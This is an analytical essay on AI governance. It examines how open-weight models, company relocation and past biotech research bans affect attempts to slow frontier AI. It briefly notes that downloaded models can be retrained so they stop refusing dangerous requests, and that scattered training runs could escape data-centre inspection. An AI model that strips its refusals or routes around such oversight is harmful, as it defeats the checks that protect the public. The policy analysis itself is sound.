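Chinese developers share many of their inventions by publishing whole models. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so open weights seem to weaken any brake on AI. They could spread existing capabilities to everyone, including people a government wants to keep them from. They might also let people advance AI further while closed developers, who keep their weights private, stand still, and only that would undo a delay to the frontier.

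### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its index. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the makers of a programming test called WeirdML, finds longer lags. For each of 17 benchmarks, the analysts measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. In the spring of 2026, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't look up.

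The research firm SemiAnalysis took a third approach in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). It divided the history of language models into three periods and measured how long open models took to match an early closed model from each.

| Period | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | about 17 |
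| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. But three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, so six months is a fairer figure for the last period. The catch-up times also measure how long it took to match a model that the closed developers have since surpassed. The WeirdML team found that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

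Even between the same two companies' models, the measured lag depends heavily on the method. R1 passed several of o1-preview's scores on individual benchmarks after 4.3 months. SemiAnalysis puts the lag at 8.5 months because it counts until an updated R1 matched o1-preview's combined score.

Training towards well-known tests probably explains much of why open models' lag is longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag on real work is longer still. However, private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks.

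Epoch's data also fit a lag longer than four months. The average gap between open and closed models since January was eight points, and the best score usually takes nearly seven months to rise that far. Most of the best open models are now Chinese, so the lag should be close to the six to eight months that CFR estimated for China as a whole. Most of this evidence fits a lag of about half a year on familiar tasks and up to ten months on unfamiliar ones. The top closed score has jumped since then, so the current lag may be longer.

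### Spreading a capability that already exists

Open models spread quickly after release. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports more than 10 billion total downloads of Chinese open models. Many users never download a model, because hosting companies run it for them. One such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which SemiAnalysis says is twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

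Hardware costs somewhat limit private use of open models. Running the most capable ones at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). But a user can rent the chips by the hour and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

A rule that keeps an existing capability off the market works only until an open model catches up, which has recently taken about four to ten months. The American withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted twenty days, which was too short for an open model to catch up. A permanent ban on selling a model that is good at hacking would give software companies perhaps half a year to fix their flaws.

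If the closed developers halted while open developers kept their usual speed, within a year anyone could download a model as capable as the best closed ones. The halt would still delay more capable models, but the dangers of existing models would spread.

### Improving a model after release

Anyone with the weights can **fine-tune** the model, which means training it a little further on new examples or by reinforcement learning. They can connect it to tools such as a web browser, or write software that lets it work as an agent. They can also let it reason longer before answering, have it produce many answers and pick the best, or distil it into another model.

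Davidson, Denain and colleagues measured improvements made to models after their initial training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques they reviewed raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These gains apply to particular tasks and don't simply add up when techniques are combined. Developers also now build many of the techniques into their models before release.

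Epoch's scores give a rough measure across many skills. The table converts each gain into months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The Claude models are closed, but longer reasoning works the same way in open ones.

| Change | Points gained | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons for up to 16,000 tokens | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons for up to 64,000 tokens | 3.0 | 2.6 |
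| Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasons for up to 32,000 tokens | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek turns V3 into R1 (May 2025 version) | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek goes from that R1 to V3.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

Longer reasoning soon stops helping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained two points from its first 16,000 tokens and only one more from the next 48,000.

DeepSeek's gains are more impressive. V3, R1 and V3.2 all come from the same base model, the product of the long initial training run. DeepSeek improved it by nearly 12 points in eleven months, almost as fast as the frontier moved. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute imply that these improvements took about 8 × 10²³ operations, only about a quarter of the compute used to train V3. Many companies and universities could afford that much compute, which would cost just under $1 million on B300 chips rented at $4 an hour each, excluding failed experiments and salaries.

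But DeepSeek was following a leader, and much of its gain came from adding the kind of reasoning that OpenAI had already shown to work. Today's open models already have it. The scores are also imprecise: V3.2's margin of error spans nine points.

Suppose nobody trained a new base model, but people were free to improve existing ones. If an open model started eight points behind the frontier and improved as much as V3 did, it would end nearly four points ahead of the old record. That lead equals about three months of normal progress and would take roughly a year to achieve. Further gains would require another idea as good as reasoning, or a larger base model. Closed companies could do the same with their better models unless the halt forbade it. A halt that covered only very large training runs would not prevent this kind of improvement, which uses less than a hundredth of the compute in a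 10²⁶-operation run.

### Training the next base model

Someone who downloads open weights can't train a new base model this cheaply. At the same rental price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $110 million, and the experiments before it usually cost even more. Existing weights can save some of this work, for instance by producing training data, but the developer still needs the chips.

Volunteers could in principle pool chips over the internet, but the chips in a training run have to keep combining their results, and internet connections are slow. The H800's slowed links carried 400 gigabytes a second, over 3,000 times as much as a one-gigabit internet connection. Scattered groups reduce the communication needed by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then exchange a compressed summary of the changes.

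This method works, but only on a much smaller scale than the frontier. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. That took 6 × 10²² operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B, whose developers described it in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5 × 10²³ operations by the same rule. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 210 times as large as Covenant-72B's.

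The scattered runs grew about eightfold in sixteen months, and at that rate they would reach 10²⁶ operations around August 2029. Two runs are a poor basis for a forecast, and larger ones would need thousands more chips from owners willing to lend them. But if a halt lasted into the 2030s, scattered training could become a practical way to train new base models, and inspectors of large data centres might miss it.

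### Who pays for open models

For now, new open base models come from companies that pay for large training runs and then release the weights for free, but these companies don't do so consistently. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that outside developers would help improve Meta's models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, although Epoch AI noted that month that the company planned to eventually offer open versions of its next models.

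Alibaba has also switched between closed and open models. It kept the weights of Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus private, then announced in July that it would release those of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Baidu went from closed to open, citing DeepSeek's success. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was well behind GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and which scored nine points higher on Epoch's index.

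Chinese start-ups have good commercial reasons to release open weights while they are behind. Webster points out that DeepSeek's release attracted attention that other companies want when they look for investors and staff. A company short of chips also struggles to serve users while it trains its next model, but if its weights are open, other companies can serve those users. Alibaba may gain cloud customers from people who start with Qwen. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which may please officials in Beijing.

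A company would give up more revenue by giving away the best model in the world than by giving away the third best. If American companies halted and Moonshot took the lead, it could charge customers who had no better alternative, and it would need less of the publicity that open releases bring. Chinese companies might therefore become less open just as their models began to set the frontier. None has been in that position, so this is a guess from their incentives.

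Large Chinese companies that aren't among the usual AI leaders can also fund open models. In July, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). If such companies keep releasing them, open models won't depend on any one start-up or on American chips. But Meituan's project needed a huge cluster, and Beijing could block the release of its next model.

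### Restrictions on open release

In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) also describes a proposal by Chinese legal experts under which developers could release basic models after a simple filing, while the most sensitive ones would stay private or inside China.

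In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness but also asked for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, since the state already controls the platforms they would need. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more likely reason for one.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of some models abroad but would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt anything already public. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for open release, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power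 the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model yet, in November. The draft rules have not stopped open releases so far, but they would give Beijing a convenient way to do so.

The US government has focused on discouraging Americans from using Chinese models. Officials have discussed limits on government purchases and security warnings, and the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By October 2026, it had not listed any over their open models or distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November, the Trump administration weighed a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration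 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

American companies mostly want to keep open weights legal. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others signed a letter against a ban, and OpenAI joined them days later. Anthropic also opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to CEPA. The White House's voluntary testing framework currently exempts American open-weight models, but a large jump in their abilities could end the exemption (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

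None of the American measures would prevent a Chinese company from training a model or publishing it from Beijing. Even under a complete ban on American use of their models, Chinese developers would lose customers but keep their chips.

### Whether open development could set the pace

People who only download weights could not replace the closed frontier. They might advance it by a few months' worth of progress through fine-tuning and better tools, but further progress would depend on a company or government that could pay for a new base model. At present that would most likely be a Chinese company, which Parrack's estimate implies would move at about half the American speed. Publishing its models would not make the company much faster.

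It would shorten the worldwide delay, though. In the earlier example of a 12-month halt, American companies could restart from the published weights and methods, so later capabilities would arrive 9.5 months late instead of 12.

Open weights would matter more if China joined the halt. Mistral and other developers far behind the frontier could download the best Chinese model instead of spending years catching up, and any with enough chips could then try to improve on it. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore last longer if both countries stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models before it began.

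## Companies that withhold products or threaten to move

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them across a border in minutes, but the companies that train new models are harder to move because they have offices, staff and contracts. When a state or country passes a rule that an AI company dislikes, the company can withhold a product there, threaten to leave, or move its legal seat. It can also move its research, which is the only one of these responses that changes where frontier models are built.

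### Late launches in Europe

Most of the well-known cases of withheld AI products come from the European Union (EU).

| Product | Likely legal reason | When people in the EU got it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024) | Digital Markets Act | Five months late |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models (2024) | Data protection law | European companies still excluded in August 2026 |
| Siri AI on iPhones (2026) | Digital Markets Act | Not yet by 2 November 2026 |
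| Anthropic's most powerful model (2026) | American limits on its release | Three months late |

None of these delays came from an AI safety law. The Digital Markets Act requires the biggest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data.

In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in Europe. It brought the features to European iPhones and iPads at the end of March 2025 (Apple, 2025), five months after their first launch, according to PPC Land's *Apple Intelligence expands to support eight new languages* (2025). European law may explain only part of the wait. The blog post *New Apple Intelligence Features and Languages* questions whether there was a European delay at all, because until that day the features worked only in versions of English.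 The same update added Japanese and Korean, so speakers of those languages waited just as long without any European law. Irish users, however, had to wait even though they needed no translation.

In June 2026, Apple delayed the EU release of Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple complained that the EU's Digital Markets Act would require it to give every rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control of their apps. It had offered to build a safer go-between for rival assistants and phase it in over 18 months. The European Commission replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, as quoted in ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

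Apple still offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU. The assistant runs on Google's technology, and Google offers its own Gemini assistant there, so Europeans are missing a phone feature rather than a frontier capability. In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), the German technology site MobiFlip suspects that Apple blamed the EU for a product it hadn't finished. The site guesses that the final version will reach Europe in the spring of 2027, at the same time as everywhere else.

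Meta's refusal has lasted longer. In July 2024 it announced that it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024) attributes the decision to the difficulty of training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not to the AI Act, which the EU was then finalizing. Britain has a nearly identical privacy law, but Meta planned to launch there because it was less uncertain about how British regulators would apply the law.

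According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the restriction applies only to people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. An American company's Paris office may build a product on these models and sell it to Europeans, while a French start-up may not use them at all. That gives the start-up a reason to move its legal seat, though its engineers could stay where they are.

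American policy can also delay a launch in Europe. In September 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU had waited three months for the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the US order that took Anthropic's two newest models off the market that June and barred foreign nationals from using them. It also reports that one of the models returned at first only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

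Withholding a product can slow the frontier only indirectly, by reducing the developer's revenue. If every leading developer gave up a market that supplied a fifth of its revenue and cut its research compute by the same share, research would run about 11% slower under the square-root rule, and the frontier would lose five to six weeks of progress a year. The loss would probably be smaller, because the chips that had served those customers could run experiments instead. The European cases were all much smaller than this, since each company withheld a few products and kept selling the rest.

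### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply but "if we can't comply we will cease operating", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. By the time the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, OpenAI had agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which tells companies how to meet them.

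California heard similar warnings in 2024 about SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic, which like OpenAI is based in San Francisco, thought the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so it is unknown whether anyone would have left because of it.

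Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the safety plans and incident reports but dropped the harsher parts. Anthropic had endorsed it. Companies that disliked state AI laws mostly lobbied and spent money on elections rather than relocating, and no leading developer seems to have left because of SB 53. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed leaving California in 2025, but because the state was resisting a corporate restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave and then promised the state's attorney general that it would stay.

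This is decent evidence that companies exaggerate when they warn about modest rules, but much weaker evidence that they exaggerate about strict ones. SB 53 fines a company at most $1 million per violation and mainly requires documents that the leading developers were already writing, so leaving would have cost far more than complying. An order to halve research would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

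### Manus and the legal seat

The best-documented move by an AI company is that of Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched an AI agent called Manus in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm. US rules had restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January of that year. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the start-up closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore, which let it get around those restrictions.

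The move paid off at first, when Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its earlier valuation. China's main planning agency then ordered the companies to undo the sale, and Beijing cited national security, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus also had to delete some data users had created since the sale.

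The founders were back in charge by September, but the ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese company Tencent the largest shareholder in Manus, which had left China to attract American money.

Manus moved to escape an American investment rule, not a limit on AI development. It built its agent on other companies' models, including Claude, so its move took no frontier research out of China. But the case shows that moving abroad may not free a company from its home government's control. Beijing exerted power over a company in Singapore and a buyer in California, both of which had reasons to stay on good terms with it. Washington would have at least as much power over an American developer that tried to leave. It has already used export controls to decide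 who could use Anthropic's models, and it could try to use such controls to stop a company from taking its model weights abroad.

A company can also move its headquarters without moving its engineers. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, and fourteen months later it named Palo Alto, California, its global engineering headquarters. If an AI company did the same, its researchers would continue their work in the same buildings, even though the move would look like an exodus in the news.

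### Rules on sale and rules on development

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it has its offices. A company that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still be covered unless it gave up its European customers. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Wiener gave the same answer to warnings about SB 1047, which would have applied to developers doing business in California even if they moved their headquarters elsewhere.

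The reach of a sales rule depends on whether a company can make a separate version for one market. Apple can turn off a feature on European iPhones and keep it on American ones. An AI developer can't as easily limit safety work done during training to one market, because it sells the same model everywhere. If the EU requires such work, Americans will probably get the safer model too. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this spread of European standards the Brussels effect.

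The weakness of a rule on sales is that it takes effect late. The AI Act generally exempts research on a model before it goes on the market, so a company could keep advancing the frontier in-house without selling anything in Europe.

A rule on development can stop the work itself, but only within the jurisdiction that made it. If California banned very large training runs, its companies could carry on almost as before, since they already use data centres in other states. OpenAI has a huge one in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses one of Amazon's in Indiana. A limit on what researchers in California may work on would be harder to avoid.

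A large market could admit only models from companies that respect its limits everywhere. A developer that moved its research abroad would then still have to follow the limits or lose that market's customers. This would work best for the United States or the EU, since companies could more easily give up a small market. It would not restrain developers that already had few customers in the market that set the limits, as with many Chinese companies in the United States.

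Companies can sometimes avoid a rule without moving. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and according to Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. Anthropic is still subject to the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but a smaller developer with good algorithms could build similarly capable models without ever being covered.

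### What holds research in place

A developer that wants to leave a country has to persuade its researchers to come along. Many would have to move their families and apply for visas, and those who refused could join a rival. The risk of losing researchers to a rival is smaller when the rule also covers rivals, because those who stay behind can't do the forbidden research for anyone else nearby.

Data centres are even harder to move. A large one needs as much electricity as a city, and a new site may wait years for a grid connection. Developers also sign long contracts for chips, and their investors would have to pay for a second set of buildings before the first had earned back its cost. However, researchers don't need to live near the chips. Engineers in China have run training jobs in other countries, and an American company could likewise put its researchers in London and keep its chips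 in Texas.

Moving between American states is easier than moving abroad, since researchers keep their visas and the company keeps its data centres. In 2009 the economist Daniel Wilson found that state tax credits for research raised research spending in the states that offered them, but that nearly all of the increase came from other states. Wilson and Enrico Moretti later found that leading scientists also tend to move to states with lower taxes. If a strict state law works like a tax, it could push research into neighbouring states and barely reduce the national total.

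There is little evidence on how regulation affects AI companies in particular. Researchers have mostly measured product launches and data use, which are weak evidence of where a company does its research. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports one study of launches. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones after the GDPR took effect and found that the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing. That study covered ordinary firms using cloud services and doesn't show that they moved. AI developers are also too few, and the laws too new, for good statistics on relocation.

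### When moving would be worth it

A rough calculation shows why the rules passed so far have not driven developers away. Suppose that moving a research team to another state sets a company back three months. A rule that slowed its research by 1% would take 25 years to cause the same delay, while a rule that halved its speed would take six months. The slowdown from SB 53 is much closer to 1%, and is probably smaller than that for most developers.

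Suppose California did halve the speed of research for two years. If the companies stayed, they would lose 12 months of progress. If they all moved to Texas, they would lose only three, and the frontier would be delayed by the same amount. The leakage rate would be 75%, although the leaders would still be American and China would not have caught up. Strict limits on research in a single state are therefore the local rules most likely to shift development. Laws on privacy, competition or disclosure are more likely to change which products people can buy and when.

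A national limit would be harder for companies to escape by moving, at least at first. Moving a whole company abroad might delay its work by a year rather than three months, and the US government could block the transfer of model weights and chips. Moves to allied countries would also be easier to prevent than development in China, because allied governments could adopt the same limit.

A company can shift its work abroad gradually. Several American developers already have research offices in Europe and Asia, and they could put each new team there without moving existing ones. The headquarters, most of the staff and the tax records would remain in the United States for years, so officials who watched only for departures could miss much of the shift.

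## Where research went after bans on stem cells, cloning and gene editing

No country has banned frontier AI research, so nobody knows how many researchers would leave if one did. In biology, some countries have restricted research on human embryonic stem cells, human cloning and embryo editing since the 1990s, while others have allowed more. In each case, one can ask whether researchers moved, whether other countries did more of the work, and whether results came later worldwide.

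### What the United States restricted in 2001

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Researchers hoped to repair damaged tissue with them, but obtaining them usually destroys the embryo.

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study new lines with money from companies, donors or states. The policy led to the first federal grants for this research, since the Clinton administration had invited applications but had not awarded any grants. However, the Clinton guidelines would also have allowed federal funding for work on new lines created with private money.

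Bush had said that more than sixty stem cell lines would qualify for federal funding. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that five years later the approved list had only 21, all grown on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in medicine. A laboratory that also used unapproved lines had to keep that work physically separate from its federally funded research. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego stayed in the United States but told The Scientist that he was "limiting my effort in this field" (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*).

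### Whether stem cell scientists left

The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in September 2001. His departure became a standard example of the harm done by Bush's stem cell policy, but he had decided to leave before Bush announced it (Vaughan 2012). Early that year, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, had cancelled his grant application. His remaining stem cell funding came from one company, Geron, and he worried that it might lose interest.

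Britain had just voted to allow the research, and Cambridge offered Pedersen a chair. The British government's Medical Research Council hurried through a grant under a scheme worth up to £1 million, according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK*. Pedersen helped found what became the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute, a major research centre, and returned to the United States in 2018.

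Singapore also recruited well-known scientists. Alan Colman, who had helped clone Dolly the sheep, came from Scotland in 2002, and the cancer geneticists Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins came from the US National Cancer Institute in 2006. But Colman left a country with very permissive rules, so Singapore's money and facilities probably attracted him more than its laws did. Copeland and Jenkins moved back to the United States about five years later.

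To find out how common such moves were, Levine surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists in late 2005 and, soon afterwards, 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. Working in a state with restrictive laws raised a stem cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

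Heads of stem cell laboratories were also 5.3 times as likely as heads of laboratories in other fields to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year, according to Levine's figures in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). But only 35% of the stem cell scientists he contacted gave usable answers, and those thinking of leaving may have been more likely to reply. BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* quotes Levine's warning that there were "too few international offers" for firm conclusions, and adds that scientists who receive offers don't necessarily move.

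Addresses on published papers show no mass move abroad by American researchers on human embryonic stem cells. Among those who changed cities, the share going abroad rose in 2003, but not by a statistically significant amount, and soon fell back. The share moving to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006. Californians had voted in November 2004 to spend $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years, partly because they feared losing more scientists like Pedersen.

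Others left government but stayed in the country. Mahendra Rao, a stem cell chief at the NIH, resigned because he did not expect the policy to change within a couple of years (Pallarito, *NIH stem cell chief resigns*), and joined an American biotechnology company.

### Whether other countries did more

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 articles published by the end of 2004 that used or created human embryonic stem cells. From 2002 on, papers by foreign teams outnumbered those by purely American teams by about five to three. Yet newcomers had not been deterred, since 32 of the 74 institutions that entered the field in 2003 and 2004 were American. Only 19 of the 132 articles involved cell lines on which the US government would not fund research, so a shortage of permitted lines can explain only part of the gap.

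Other countries were also expanding their research overall, which might have produced the gap even without Bush's policy. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, corrected for this by comparing the field with RNA interference (RNAi), a way of silencing genes. Like stem cell research, RNAi began with an American breakthrough in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. The three researchers counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNAi. If Americans cited the stem cell papers less than their record in RNAi would suggest, the policy was a likely cause.

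By this measure, American stem cell research fell 51% short in 2001, 59% short in 2002 and 2003, and 29% short from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The country's top 25 universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions did not. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell short only in 2001.

The drop came surprisingly early. Research takes six months to a year to appear in print, so most papers published in 2001 must have been under way before August. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged research, so their figures measure the effect of that uncertainty as well as the policy.

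*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers up to 2010 and found no significant loss overall. The table gives each group's share of the world's papers.

| Researchers in | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNAi |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
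| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Singapore (permissive) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Germany (restrictive) | 4% | 8% | 7% |

The American share looks normal, but that may be because Germany, Japan, France and Italy cut back. Compared only with the permissive countries, the United States did worse. Americans published 92 RNAi papers for every 100 from those countries, but only 63 papers on human embryonic stem cells for every 100. The second figure is about 31% lower than the first, close to the shortfall Furman and colleagues found. When other stem cell research replaces RNAi in the comparison, the shortfall is only 7%. Furman and colleagues distrust that comparison because scientists who gave up on human embryos could switch to other stem cell research.

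Permissive countries therefore gained ground, most clearly at the expense of countries with strict rules and probably also of the United States. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as a reason to enter the field. But Israeli and Singaporean scientists were already pioneers before 2001, so some of their later success would have come anyway.

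Money from donors and states limited the damage in America. By 2006, donors had given about $50 million to the stem cell institute that Harvard set up in 2004. According to Vakili and colleagues, American states provided $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent on human embryonic stem cell research the following year. But the state money came too late to start the recovery. Lawsuits delayed California's programme, which made its first grants in April 2006, two years after American output had begun to rebound.

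### How much later the results came

None of these studies measured a delay for the whole world. The following rough estimate assumes that Americans would otherwise have published a third of the papers, as they did in RNAi, and that nobody else made up for the loss. A 59% American shortfall would then have cut the world's output by 20%. If the field was growing by 50% a year, it would have been six or seven months behind in 2002 and 2003. The later shortfall of 29% would have put it about three months behind. Extra work in Singapore or Britain would have shortened both delays.

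The policy might also have slowed foreign research. *Minding the Stem Cell Gap*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the policy, argued that the policy steered a large part of the world's funding towards old, contaminated cell lines and made collaboration harder. If so, some of the American delay would have spread abroad, much as *America First* predicts for AI.

Countries with permissive rules did not get far ahead. In 2004 a South Korean team announced that it had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but the result was fraudulent. A team in Oregon succeeded in 2013. In 2010 Geron, also American, became the first company to treat a patient with cells grown from human embryonic stem cells.

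In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto made a substitute for embryonic stem cells by adding four genes to mouse skin cells, which turned them into cells much like embryonic ones. A year later it did the same with human cells. Japan had strict rules on human embryonic stem cells, and Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid destroying embryos. This is a better example of a restriction encouraging a useful invention than any from the chip controls so far. But Yamanaka found the four genes through research on mouse embryonic stem cells, so a ban on all embryonic stem cell research might have prevented the discovery.

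### Cloning a human being

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell and implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had made Dolly the sheep this way, after 276 failures. Dozens of countries soon banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a non-binding declaration. The United States never passed a federal ban, although several states have their own.

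A few people promised to get around the bans. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, an American colleague, said in 2001 that they would clone a baby in a country they would not name. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced a DNA test. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone.

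The bans are only part of the reason there have been no confirmed births of cloned humans. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep, in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. A similar attempt with humans would put many women through failed pregnancies and might produce very ill children. There is also little demand, because infertile couples have safer options. A respected scientist who tried it would risk their career, because most colleagues would condemn the result. Gaps in the law hardly mattered because so few people wanted to clone a human.

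### Edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child from his experiment was born in 2019. He Jiankui had studied in the United States but returned to China in 2012, so he did not move to escape American restrictions. China's guidelines had barred such pregnancies since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, and he worked largely in secret.

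More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment within days. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and scientists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and no birth followed. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in China has faced up to seven years in prison.

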